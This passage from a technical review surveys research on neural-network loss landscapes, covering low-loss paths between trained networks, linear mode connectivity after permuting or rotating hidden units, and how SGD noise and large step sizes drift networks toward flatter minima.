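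Draxler and colleagues attribute the low barriers to spare capacity. Their example is a network that uses two hidden units to compute exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Swapping the hidden units gives another solution, but every path between the two solutions misclassifies at least one of the four possible inputs. A third unit can stand in for one of the others while they swap, much as in the moves Şimşek and colleagues describe. Draxler and colleagues also cite an earlier study of a small network with one hidden layer, in which high barriers between solutions with three hidden units disappeared when the researchers added more units.

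### Failed reruns and a layer-by-layer method

If a search finds a path between two networks, they are connected at the highest loss measured along it, provided the loss does not exceed that value between the sampled points. A failed search does not show that the networks are disconnected, because a better search might find a path. This affects how to interpret a later attempt to repeat the 2018 results.

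In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) ran the original AutoNEB code four times on ResNet-20 with its standard settings. The highest loss on each path ranged from 0.52 to 1.65, far above the published 0.032. Part of the difference may be because Draxler and colleagues replaced bad paths with better ones before averaging, but AutoNEB is clearly unreliable on a single pair of networks.

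Tian and colleagues also criticize the evidence of Garipov and colleagues, whose released training script uses the same random seed by default. Running it twice without changing the seed produces two networks with identical starting weights. When Tian and colleagues did this, the trained networks still had a cosine similarity between 0.45 and 0.98 in each layer, where 1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones. They then tried to connect two VGG-16 networks with different seeds, but the loss on the curve rose above 1.15.

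The published curves did not necessarily join near-copies. The released script uses PyTorch, but Garipov and colleagues report running the curve experiments in TensorFlow, a different software library. They also report a test error of 90% on the straight line between their VGG-16 networks, which would be surprising if the networks were nearly identical. The failed rerun is still a reason to doubt how reliably the method connects independent networks.

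Tian and colleagues propose a method that moves one network gradually toward the other, starting with a few layers and adding more in stages. Each step has four parts:

1. Move the weights of the chosen layers a small fraction of the way toward the destination.
2. Rescale each layer's weights to restore their original variance. Averaging unrelated weights shrinks them: the midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of only about 0.71.
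3. Train the network briefly until its loss is low again.
4. Rescale the weights once more and record the result as the next point on the path.

The order in which the layers are moved matters most. Tian and colleagues recommend going from input to output. Moving all layers at once worked for a small digit classifier but failed for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

They repeated the procedure at least ten times each for ResNet-18, another convolutional network and a small image transformer, all on CIFAR-10. The training loss always stayed below 0.1. For ResNet-18 it stayed near 0.04, the level at which training in part 3 was set to stop. With more computation and tuning, one path stayed below 0.006. Finding a path took about 21 hours on one H100, a data-center chip, while AutoNEB took about 6.5 hours.

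The method can also connect networks trained with different amounts of weight decay. It first shrinks the larger weights toward zero, retraining along the way, until they match the scale of the other network's weights. Tian and colleagues suggest that all solutions found by SGD may lie in a single connected low-loss region. Their results on image classifiers are consistent with this, but a limited number of pairs cannot establish it for all solutions or tasks.

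In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) extended the method to a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and to NanoCLIP, a small model that matches pictures with captions. For the diffusion model, they moved corresponding layers from the two halves of the network, starting with the outermost ones. For NanoCLIP, they alternated between the image and text layers. They replaced plain SGD with an adaptive optimizer because SGD often failed to bring the loss back down.

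The training loss stayed below 0.04 for the diffusion model and reached at most 0.09 for NanoCLIP. With AutoNEB, the highest losses were 0.17 for the diffusion model and 6.69 for NanoCLIP. Yao and colleagues connected only one pair of networks of each kind, so these results show that such paths can exist but not how common they are.

### Performance on new data along a path

A path-finding method controls only the quantity it minimizes. Garipov and colleagues show this with ReLU classifiers that don't use batch normalization, a step that rescales values inside a network. Multiplying every weight by a number t between 0 and 1, and each bias by a suitable power of t, multiplies all the outputs by the same factor. In a five-layer network, t = 1/2 divides the outputs by 32. The largest output stays the largest, so the network assigns every input to the same class as before. Shrinking one trained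 network to zero and then growing another from zero therefore gives a path with high accuracy everywhere except at zero. But the training loss rises substantially along the path, because the scaled-down networks are less confident in their correct answers.

The training loss can also stay low while performance on new data gets worse. For one wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, Garipov and colleagues found a chain along which every network classified all the training images correctly and the training loss never exceeded 0.037. Test error on that chain reached 10.4%, compared with about 4.5% at the endpoints. On the Bézier curve between the same networks, test error never exceeded 4.8%, so it depends on the path as well as the endpoints. Tian and colleagues likewise saw the test loss of ResNet-18 rise along paths with low training loss.

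For the diffusion model, the test loss reached 0.15 on the path but was about 0.04 at the end. Yao and colleagues also generated 1,000 pictures with each of 41 networks along the path and measured how closely the pictures resembled real ones. Networks in the middle of the path generally produced worse pictures than those at either end, although the training loss hardly changed. Two solutions that generalize well can therefore be connected through solutions that fit the training data about as well but generalize worse.

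### Proofs for wide networks

*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proves that certain networks have only one connected basin at every loss level. The first version of the theorem requires linearly independent training inputs, so each input must have at least as many numbers as there are training examples. The layers must also become narrower toward the output, and the activation function must be strictly monotonic and take every real value. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, satisfies this condition, but ordinary ReLU does not.

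Under these conditions, the first layer can be chosen to produce any desired outputs on the training data, as long as the later layers' weight matrices have full rank. The proof uses this to connect two networks, A and B. First, A's later layers change gradually into B's, while its first layer adjusts to keep the training outputs the same. The networks now differ only in their first layers, which then change so that both networks' outputs move in a straight line toward the same outputs with lower loss. The loss is a convex function of the outputs, so it never rises above its starting value on either path, and the two paths meet.

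Nguyen extends this result to any distinct training inputs by widening the network. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2021) restates the key step as a lemma. If a layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, it can change continuously until its activations on those examples are linearly independent, without changing the network's outputs. The later layers then receive linearly independent inputs, as the first theorem requires.

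If one hidden layer has more units than there are training examples, every starting point has a path along which the loss never rises and gets arbitrarily close to its minimum. If the first hidden layer has twice as many units as there are examples, the set of parameters with loss at or below any given level is connected, including the zero-loss set. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, that means 120,000 units, whereas the main digit classifier that Lanzillotta and Hofmann studied had 128. Some width condition is necessary, because Sun and colleagues cite networks with one unit fewer than the number of examples that have a bad local minimum, though only for specially chosen labels and activation functions.

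*From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) reviews proofs with other assumptions. Kuditipudi and colleagues derive low-loss paths from the dropout stability of trained networks, meaning that the loss stays low when some of the hidden units are switched off. Suppose that networks A and B each have one hidden layer and keep a low loss with half of their units switched off. A's unused half can take on the incoming weights of B's useful half without changing the output, because the outgoing weights of the unused half are zero. The outgoing weights then shift gradually from A's half to B's. This moves the outputs in a straight line, so a convex loss never exceeds the higher loss of the two reduced networks. The argument does not require a particular number of units per training example, but it applies only to networks that are dropout stable.

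Continuous symmetries can also connect solutions. Baturin notes that Zhao and colleagues have derived explicit connecting curves from them. In a simple example, rescaling moves a solution along one branch of the hyperbola.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Freeman and Bruna prove that the rise in loss needed to connect two solutions shrinks as the layer gets wider. In a wide layer, some units must have nearly the same incoming weights. Merging them hardly changes the output and frees units to hold a small network with low loss. A path from each solution can then shift the outgoing weights to this same small network, where the two paths meet.

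The original proof uses the squared loss. Baturin adapts it to losses with bounded slope, such as two-class cross-entropy, and calculates how fast the barrier shrinks as the network widens. The network has no biases, each hidden unit's incoming weight vector has length at most 1, and the loss includes a penalty on the outgoing weights. For any fixed loss level above the lowest value that such networks can approach, any two solutions below that level can be joined by a path that rises above it by at most a constant times m^(−1/(n − 1)), where m is the number of hidden units and n ≥ 2 is the number of inputs. With one input and at least four hidden units, the path doesn't need to rise above the level.

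This bound falls quickly as the network gets wider only when there are few inputs. Halving it takes twice the width with two inputs, 1,024 times the width with 11, and 2²⁵⁵ times the width with the 256 inputs of the digit classifier. The true barriers may shrink much faster, since the bound covers the worst pair of solutions.

Baturin tested the construction on 900 pairs of small trained networks with one, two or four inputs. For all 720 pairs with at least 16 hidden units, the better of two path-finding methods found paths that stayed within 0.000017 of the chosen loss level, while straight lines rose above it by 0.0027 to 0.096. But every trained network with 32 or more units already had at least four silent units, so these networks didn't need the merging step in the proof. The experiment confirms that the paths exist for these pairs but gives little evidence about the predicted rate.

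## When is the path between two solutions a straight line?

A straight line between two trained networks is a stricter test than the curved paths of the last section, because there is no path to search for. Every network on the line is a weighted average of the two networks at its ends, θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, with α between 0 and 1. The loss barrier is the largest rise of the loss above the level interpolated between the endpoints:

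B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − (1 − α)L(θ₁) − αL(θ₂)].

Two solutions are linearly mode connected if this barrier is close to zero.

In the two-unit network with output (ab + cd)x and target 1, the solutions (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) differ only in which hidden unit produces the output. At their midpoint all four parameters equal 1/2, so the output is x/2 and the loss is 1/4. Both endpoints have zero loss, so the barrier is 1/4. Swapping the hidden units of the second network changes its parameters to (1, 1, 0, 0) and removes the barrier without changing the function the network computes. Much of the research on linear mode connectivity is about how many of the barriers between real networks also come from differences in the order of hidden units.

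### Copies that share their early training

Two networks can also end up linearly connected because they share part of their training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how much shared training this takes:

1. Train one network from random weights for k steps.
2. Make two copies and train each to the end with different SGD noise, meaning a different random order of the examples and different random alterations to the images.
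3. Measure the error of 30 evenly spaced networks on the line between the two results.

They call the network stable at step k if the error on the line rises less than 2 percentage points above the average error at the endpoints.

| Network | Data | Shared training needed for stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | MNIST | None |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
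| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When two copies of a network started from identical weights but shared no training, the error somewhere on the line between their trained weights was as high as random guessing for every network except the small LeNet. For ResNet-20, sharing the first 2,000 of 63,000 training steps was enough to remove this rise in error.

Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the result by itself. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full length after the split, and the barriers hardly changed. A more serious qualification is that the two ImageNet figures refer to test error. Measured by training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 was not stable at any split point they tried.

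Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, extended the experiment from two copies to many. After a late enough split, random weighted averages of all the copies almost always had a lower training loss than the copies themselves, while random steps away from the copies almost always raised the loss. Even with more than 300 copies of one small network, there was no sign that the low-loss region between them was running out of new directions. The region was also large, since the copies ended about as far from each other as they had traveled from the start. These runs therefore seem to share a straight-line basin as a group, not only in pairs.

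Yunis found that the agreement between copies' weight matrices changed at the point in training when copies begin to end up in the same region, while the local curvature showed no sudden change. Linearly connected copies shared a small number of top singular vectors, the directions in which a matrix stretches its input the most. Branches trained with the same split time and the same later data order, but without a common early run, had neither the shared directions nor the linear connection. Similar training after the split is therefore not enough without common weights at the split.

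### Reordering the hidden units

Networks that start from different random weights share no early training, and the loss barrier between them is typically large. In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the order of the hidden units accounts for nearly all of this barrier. As Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues restate it in *REPAIR* (2022), the conjecture is that if two sufficiently wide networks are trained by SGD on the same task, then with high probability some reordering of the hidden units in one reduces the barrier between them almost to zero.

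To test this, researchers need to find a good ordering of the hidden units. Trying them all is impossible, because a network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ orderings. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) proposes three methods. The fastest, weight matching, looks for the ordering of network B's units that brings its weights closest to network A's. Reordering does not change the length of B's weight vector, so this is the same as maximizing its dot product with A's.

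For a single hidden layer, the problem is easy. Each pair of units, one from A and one from B, gets a score equal to the dot product of their incoming weights plus that of their outgoing weights. A standard algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. In the two-unit example, A's active unit scores 0 with B's first unit and 2 with B's second, so the algorithm swaps B's units.

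With several hidden layers the choices interact, because reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best combination is then NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. Their algorithm settles for a good combination:

1. Keep the current order of every hidden layer except one.
2. Find the best pairing for that layer, given the order of its neighbors.
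3. Do the same for each of the other hidden layers, visiting them in random order.
4. Repeat the whole round until no layer changes.

Weight matching pairs units that have similar weights. It usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes and needs no data. Activation matching instead pairs units that respond similarly to the training examples, and it reduced barriers by about as much. A third method searches directly for an ordering of the units that gives the averaged network a low loss. It worked best but took far more computation.

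Ainsworth and colleagues were the first to find a zero barrier between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. Jordan and colleagues point out that these networks were wide and used layer normalization instead of the usual batch normalization. A barrier remained on ImageNet, and Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that wider networks would reduce it. Consistent with this, Entezari and colleagues had earlier found that the barrier after reordering fell to nearly zero for very wide fully connected networks on MNIST, though it rose sharply with depth.

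Width probably helps because each unit in a wide layer has more possible partners in the other network, so its best match is closer. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) cites a proof that the line between two networks has low loss if reordering units brings their weights close enough. In networks of ordinary width, the best match may be too far away.

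Reordering units cannot remove every barrier, even between networks that compute the same function. In the two-unit example, the barrier between the solutions (10, 1/10, 0, 0) and (1/10, 10, 0, 0) is about 600 in the original order and 1/4 after swapping the two units in one of them. Rescaling the first unit would remove it. Ainsworth and colleagues construct a different counterexample, in which no reordering makes two good solutions linearly connected. This is consistent with the conjecture, which covers only solutions that SGD is likely to find, but it shows that linear connectivity depends on the training method as well as the architecture. In their experiments on fully connected networks, the barrier after matching was high at the start of training and fell only gradually, so training apparently makes the units of separate networks easier to match.

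### Shrinking activations in averaged networks

The barrier rises with depth partly for a statistical reason. Jordan and colleagues found that matched units in two networks typically have a correlation of only about 0.4. Suppose two matched units in the first hidden layer have the same variance across the training inputs and a correlation of r. Before the activation function, the corresponding unit in the midpoint network computes the average of their values, which has (1 + r)/2 times the original variance. With r = 0.4, 30% of the variance is lost in one layer.

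The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but the reductions in variance appear to compound across layers. If every layer kept 70% of the variance, about 3% would remain after ten layers. If the correlation were 0.9, about 60% would remain. In a fully connected network with 35 layers, Jordan and colleagues found that the variance fell almost to zero by the end. In VGG and ResNet-50, it fell by more than a factor of ten. The last layers of the averaged network then produce nearly the same values for every input.

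The remedy, also called REPAIR, rescales and shifts the values of each hidden unit in the averaged network so that their mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those in the two original networks. This cut the barrier that remained after matching from 76 to 20 percentage points for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and by 90%, to 1.5 points, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

These results show that averaging preserves much of what the two networks have learned. They are weaker evidence for a straight-line basin, because rescaling a network's units changes its parameters and moves it off the line. The corrected networks trace a curve close to the line, and the loss on the original line is as high as before.

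### Symmetries of transformers

Transformers have many symmetries besides the order of their hidden units, and Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, use four classes of them to align networks:

- **Permutations** reorder the hidden units in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text or image separately.
- **Semi-permutations** also allow splitting. A transformer adds up the outputs of its attention heads, so the heads can change order, and two copies of a head can each supply part of its output.
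- **Orthogonal transformations** rotate or reflect the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The normalization step divides this list by its overall size, which a rotation does not change, and the neighboring weight matrices can absorb the rotation.
- **Invertible transformations** apply inside an attention head, where only the products of certain pairs of matrices affect the output. Multiplying one matrix by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse changes nothing, like multiplying a by c and dividing b by c on the hyperbola.

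The two-unit network shows why reordering units may not be enough. The barrier between (1, 1, 0, 0) and the solution in which all four parameters equal about 0.71 is about 0.02. Swapping the units of the second solution has no effect because they are identical. Rotating both the incoming weights (a, c) and the outgoing weights (b, d) by 45 degrees turns one solution into the other and removes the barrier.

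Theus and colleagues begin with a version of weight matching that covers the feed-forward units, the attention heads and the residual stream. They then refine the alignment by training it. Each step averages network A with the transformed network B, giving each a weight between 40% and 60%, and adjusts the transformation to lower the averaged network's loss. The method rounds each adjusted transformation to the nearest permutation or rotation, so B's function doesn't change.

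They tested this on Vision Transformers, which classify images, and on small language models in the style of OpenAI's GPT-2. The table gives the loss barriers on test data:

| Alignment | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style, BookCorpus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
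| Trained, with only permutations of the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained, with rotations of the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The trained method kept essentially the same permutations of units and heads that weight matching had found, so its improvement came from small corrections to the rotation of the residual stream. But it needed weight matching as a starting point. With that start, the barrier on CIFAR-10 disappeared after one or two passes through the data, but without it a barrier remained after 15.

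For the language models, a barrier of 0.41 means that the typical probability of the correct next token is about a third lower than interpolating the two models' losses would imply. The barrier could reflect a real separation between the two models or a failure to find the best alignment. The models were also small, with six layers each. The Vision Transformers had a residual stream of 256 numbers, which implies about 3 million parameters. The language models' residual stream had 512, which implies about 45 million parameters if they share one vocabulary table between input and output, as GPT-2 does. Theus and colleagues trained only two language models, and they list tests on larger, more recent ones as future work.

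### Symmetries that hold only on the data

Researchers can try to build networks whose hidden units are not interchangeable, instead of aligning the networks after training. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) study designs that replace a trainable weight matrix W with F + D ⊙ W, where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. F contains fixed numbers, and D scales individual trainable weights or switches them off. Both are part of the architecture, so they are the same in every training run. If each unit has its own pattern of fixed and missing weights, swapping two units generally changes the network's function. We might then expect separate runs to assign the same feature to the same unit, which would make the networks linearly connected without alignment.

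Removing the formal symmetry often does not remove the barrier. Suppose the two-unit network has two inputs, with the first unit connected only to x₁ and the second only to x₂, so the output is abx₁ + cdx₂. Swapping the units now changes the function. But if x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the data, the outputs on the data still depend on the weights only through ab + cd. The solutions (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) still fit the target, and the barrier between them is still 1/4. Images contain similar redundancy, since a unit that is not connected to one pixel can often recover its value from correlated pixels nearby.

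Bürgin and colleagues therefore ask how large a unit's trainable weights must be for it to compute a given feature on the data. If x₂ were always a tenth of x₁, the second unit could still produce the right output, but the product cd would have to be 10 instead of 1. Training that favors small weights, for example through weight decay, would then tend to use the first unit. Bürgin and colleagues call units identifiable when such differences in required weight size lead separate training runs to assign the same features to the same units.

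Large fixed weights in F can create these differences, but they are less effective when the data vary in few dimensions, because some units are then bound to be nearly interchangeable on the data. If m units have random fixed weights and the data vary in k dimensions, the guaranteed gap between the two most similar units is proportional to √k · m^(−2/k). For 64 units, the factor m^(−2/k) is 1/64 when k = 2 but about 0.77 when k = 32.

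In experiments on artificial data, averaging two networks reduced training accuracy less when the data had more dimensions. Bürgin and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden units and large fixed weights, then averaged them in pairs without aligning them first. Training accuracy at the midpoint was 46.4 percentage points below the endpoints for two-dimensional data, 15.7 points below for eight dimensions and 6.1 points below for 32. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks.

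The results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also show that breaking the formal symmetry is not enough to give low barriers. When the fixed weights were all zero, which amounts to removing some connections, unaligned networks still had high barriers, and reordering reduced these about as well as in ordinary networks. Large fixed weights gave low barriers without alignment in fully connected networks and, to some degree, in ResNets. However, Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network whose fixed weights dominate stays close to one with random features and cannot approximate certain functions well.

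### One basin up to symmetry?

Ainsworth and colleagues argue that loss landscapes often contain nearly a single basin once all reorderings of the hidden units are taken into account. Most experiments test a weaker claim, because they align only two networks at a time. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes weak from strong connectivity. Under weak connectivity, every pair of solutions has some reordering that removes the loss barrier on the straight line between them, but the order a network needs may depend on which network it is paired with. Strong connectivity requires one order for each network that removes the barriers between all pairs at once. The paper conjectures that the two are not equivalent, even for typical SGD solutions.

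The best matches between pairs of networks can be inconsistent with one another. In a simple example, three networks have two hidden units each, and a unit's position on a clock face represents its weights. Network A has units at 12 and 6, B at 2 and 8, and C at 4 and 10. A's unit at 12 is closest to B's unit at 2, which is closest to C's unit at 4, but C's unit at 4 is closest to A's unit at 6. Matching from A to B to C and back to A therefore swaps A's units, so no single choice of orders gives all three pairs their best match.

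This also happens with real networks. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) used the Git Re-Basin algorithm to match network A to B, B to C and C back to A. This left A's weights in a different order, with a loss barrier between the result and the original A. The paper's own method maps every network to one common ordering, so the matches always agree around a cycle. This improved accuracy by up to 20% when averaging five networks. Consistent matching alone does not guarantee low barriers, but the accuracy of the averaged network is better evidence for a shared basin than separate pairwise tests are.

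The set of solutions could also be star-shaped, meaning that at least one central solution has a low-loss line to every other solution, but the others do not necessarily have low-loss lines to each other. For example, the zero-loss set of the two-parameter network with target 0 consists of the two axes. A straight line of zero loss joins the origin to every solution, but the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (1/2, 1/2), where the loss is 1/16. If we align many networks to one reference, we therefore need to test the lines between the other networks, as well as the lines to the reference, to distinguish a star from a convex basin.

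Whether the path is straight also depends on which symmetries are permitted. For Vision Transformers, a loss barrier remained when the residual stream could only be permuted, but not when it could also be rotated. Bürgin and colleagues allow changes that preserve the outputs only on the data. This could connect more solutions, but those solutions might behave differently on other inputs. Whether linearly connected networks share internal mechanisms is a separate question.

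The clearest evidence for a convex region comes from the runs that Yunis branched from a common start, which needed no alignment. For independently trained networks, the evidence is strongest for wide networks on small image datasets. The single-basin claim is unproven at larger scales, where a barrier of 20 points remains for ResNet-50 after repair and a barrier of 0.41 remains for the small language models. Better alignment could still lower both. The zero barriers between Vision Transformers come from aligning networks in pairs, so they are equally consistent with a single convex basin, a star-shaped set and a set in which each pair needs its own alignment.

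## Where does training move once the loss is near its minimum?

The paths in the last two sections show where a network could move without raising the loss much, but not whether training follows them. At a point of zero loss the gradient is zero, so it doesn't push the network in any direction. Any further movement comes from the noise in SGD or the finite size of its steps. In the best-understood cases, both slowly move the network toward points of lower curvature.

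### Why gradient flow stops

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. For the loss (ab − 1)², it changes a at the rate −2b(ab − 1) and b at the rate −2a(ab − 1), so a² − b² stays constant. A network that starts at (2, 1) keeps a² − b² = 3 and stops at about (1.82, 0.55) on the hyperbola ab = 1, where the loss is zero. The curvature there is 7.2, compared with 4 at (1, 1), but gradient flow cannot move the network closer to (1, 1).

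With steps of finite size η, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − 4η²(ab − 1)². From (2, 1), a step with η = 0.05 lowers it from 3 to 2.97. As long as the output is wrong, moderate steps therefore move the network toward a = b, the flattest point on the branch. With small steps and no noise, the error soon vanishes and this movement stops, because the network drifts along the valley only if it keeps leaving the valley floor.

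### Noise across the valley

In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) use a simplified valley to explain the effect of noise. The loss is ½g(y)x², where y is the position along the valley floor, x is the distance from the floor and g(y) is the curvature across the valley. Noise of temperature T perturbs both coordinates. For SGD, T is roughly proportional to η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size.

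1. At a fixed y, the noise makes x fluctuate around 0 with an average square of T/g(y).
2. The slope of the loss along the valley is ½g′(y)x². It is zero on the floor, but on both sides of the floor it pushes the network toward smaller g.
3. If x fluctuates much faster than y changes, x² can be replaced by its average, so the mean force along the valley is −½T g′(y)/g(y).

A potential of ½T ln g(y) would produce this force. Although the noise has no preferred direction, on average it moves the network toward flatter parts of the valley. Di Carlo and colleagues call the force entropic because a flatter part of the valley has more volume at the same loss. They give the potential as T ln g, which omits the factor ½ in the loss and doubles the force.

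On the hyperbola, g = 2(a² + b²), which is smallest at a = b. The time the network spends in a short stretch of the valley is proportional to 1/√g, so it spends about 69% as much time in a stretch near (2, 1/2) as in an equally long one near (1, 1). But the noise also moves the network along the valley, which has no end. The network spends as much time between a = 1 and a = 10 as between a = 10 and a = 100, and the same holds for every further tenfold increase in a. Noise of this kind therefore favors (1, 1) without confining the network to any bounded region around it. The potential T ln g would confine it, so the missing factor of 1/2 matters here.

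The derivation assumes Gaussian noise that is independent from step to step and equally strong in every direction. Real SGD noise has none of these properties exactly, and its direction is especially important.

### Label noise and batch noise

Suppose we randomly change the label 1 to 1 + σ or 1 − σ before each step. Each step then multiplies a² − b² by 1 − 4η²(ab − 1 ∓ σ)², which on average shrinks it by at least a fraction 4η²σ², even at zero loss. With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, this fraction is one part in 10,000 per step, so a² − b² falls to about a third of its value in roughly 10,000 steps. Halving the learning rate quadruples this time. On the hyperbola, label noise moves the weights only straight across the valley, so it does not scatter them along the valley, and they drift steadily to a = b.

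Batch noise comes from the random choice of training examples. If the examples map input 1 to output 1 and input 2 to output 2, each example's gradient contains the factor ab − 1, so every batch has zero gradient on the hyperbola ab = 1 and SGD stops there. SGD also stops for any network that fits all its data exactly under the squared loss, because each example's gradient is proportional to its error.

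Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* that near zero error, label noise acts like a penalty on the summed squared lengths of the behavioral gradients. This sum is a² + b² for the two-parameter network, and in general it is proportional to the trace of the Hessian. Their analysis was local, covering about η^(−1.6) steps, during which the network moves a distance of only about η^0.4.

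*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, by Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), extends the result to long runs. If training starts close enough to a solution, it comes near a point where the gradient of L + λR is almost zero. Here R is the penalty on curvature and λ = ησ²/B, so higher learning rates and smaller batches strengthen the penalty. Momentum of 0.9 makes the penalty ten times as strong. At low learning rates, R is a quarter of the Hessian's trace. At higher ones, R gives extra weight to the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvalue at 95% of 2/η, the limit beyond which gradient descent becomes unstable, adds about three times as much to R as it would under the quarter-trace formula.

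Damian and colleagues tested this by starting a ResNet-18 at two solutions for CIFAR-10 that had 100% training accuracy but generalized poorly. One came from full-batch gradient descent and had 76% test accuracy. The other had 48%, because the network had memorized random labels before learning the true ones. They then continued training while flipping 20% of the labels at random. The network reached the test accuracy of ordinary SGD training from the first solution and came within 1% of it from the second. The Hessian's trace fell as test accuracy rose, though this correlation alone does not show that lower curvature caused the improvement. These runs used cross-entropy, and the random flips gave this loss a minimum at finite outputs. For the two-class logistic loss with 20% flips, the minimum is at an output of ln 4, or about 1.39.

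*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) gives a general theory. It proves that as the learning rate η goes to zero and the number of steps grows as 1/η², SGD follows a random process on the zero-loss set. Noise along the set makes the network wander, and noise across it produces a drift. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the drift lowers the product of the Hessian's positive eigenvalues, which is the many-dimensional version of lowering ln g. With label noise, the drift lowers their sum instead. The two drifts can lead to different points. For example, eigenvalues of 1 and 9 have a smaller product than 4 and 4, but a larger sum.

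The theorem requires a smooth zero-loss set on which the number of positive eigenvalues never changes, so it excludes crossings like the one at (0, 0, y) in the three-parameter network. With ordinary batch noise, the drift may not lower any fixed quantity. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever.

Li and colleagues analyze a model in which drift changes the predictions, unlike drift along the hyperbola. Each of the model's p inputs has a coefficient u² − v², and only k of the correct coefficients are nonzero. Label noise lowers a weighted sum of the u² + v² terms. For a given coefficient w, the smallest possible value of u² + v² is |w|, so the drift favors solutions whose coefficients are small in total and mostly zero. As a result, label-noise SGD needs a number of examples proportional to k ln p, while gradient descent from a large starting point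 needs a number proportional to p. For k = 10 and p = 10,000, these are about 92 and 10,000, up to constant factors.

### Large steps without noise

A high learning rate alone can keep the network off the valley floor. If the learning rate is η and the curvature across the valley is g, each step multiplies the network's displacement from the floor by about 1 − ηg. When ηg is above 2, the network jumps from side to side and lands further away each time.

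On the hyperbola, these jumps also correct themselves. With η = 0.4, the valley floor is stable only where the curvature is below 5. A network at (1.6, 0.64) has a loss of about 0.0006, but the curvature nearby is 5.9, so the loss climbs to about 0.2 over the next 11 steps. Meanwhile, a² − b² shrinks faster and faster, which moves the network to a flatter part of the valley, where the oscillation dies out. Training ends at about (1.29, 0.77), where the curvature is about 4.5. The network doesn't reach the flattest point because it stops drifting along the valley once the oscillation dies out.

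In *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold*, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) prove that this happens much more generally. They study squared losses with any number of training examples, near the part of the zero-loss set where sharpness is lowest. Gradient descent there oscillates along the Hessian's top eigenvector, shrinks its distance from the set in the other steep directions, and moves along the set toward lower sharpness. The speed of this last movement is proportional to the square of the oscillation's size. The outcome depends on how the learning rate compares with 2 divided by the lowest sharpness, which for the hyperbola is 2/4 = 0.5:

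- **Below the threshold,** the oscillation dies out exponentially fast, and training usually ends at a point that is not quite the flattest.
- **At the threshold,** training converges to a flattest point, but slowly. After t steps the remaining distance is proportional to 1/√t.
- **Slightly above the threshold,** training never settles. On the hyperbola with η = 0.55, it ends up alternating between a = b = 1.12 and a = b = 0.81.

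These results are local and require the top eigenvalue to be distinct from the second. They do not explain how a network gets near the flattest solutions. Earlier experiments found that full-batch gradient descent often increases sharpness until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near that value, a regime called the edge of stability. MacDonald and Vidal do not think their theorems explain the rise or the plateau, except at the very end of training.

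The learning rate can also adapt to the curvature. In *A New Algorithmic Approach for Finding Flat Minima*, Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin (2026) calculate each step size from the current loss and gradient so that it stays close to 2 divided by the local sharpness. The network then keeps jumping across the valley while a damping factor gradually shrinks the jumps. In a hyperbola example whose loss function is half the one used here, their method moves from (2, 1) toward (1, 1) as the loss approaches zero.

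### Curvature along low-loss paths

If noise pushes networks toward flatter points, differences in curvature could separate two solutions even when a low-loss path joins them. Di Carlo and colleagues tested this on Wide ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10. They used AutoNEB to find paths between pairs of solutions. The loss was often lower inside the paths than at the ends, but the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and estimated trace both rose sharply toward the middle.

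Part of that rise in curvature might accompany the drop in loss. But the loss dropped only between the first two points of the path and then stayed roughly constant, while the curvature kept rising. The rescaling objection to sharpness matters less here than in debates about generalization, because SGD runs in one particular set of coordinates and the curvature in those coordinates affects its movement.

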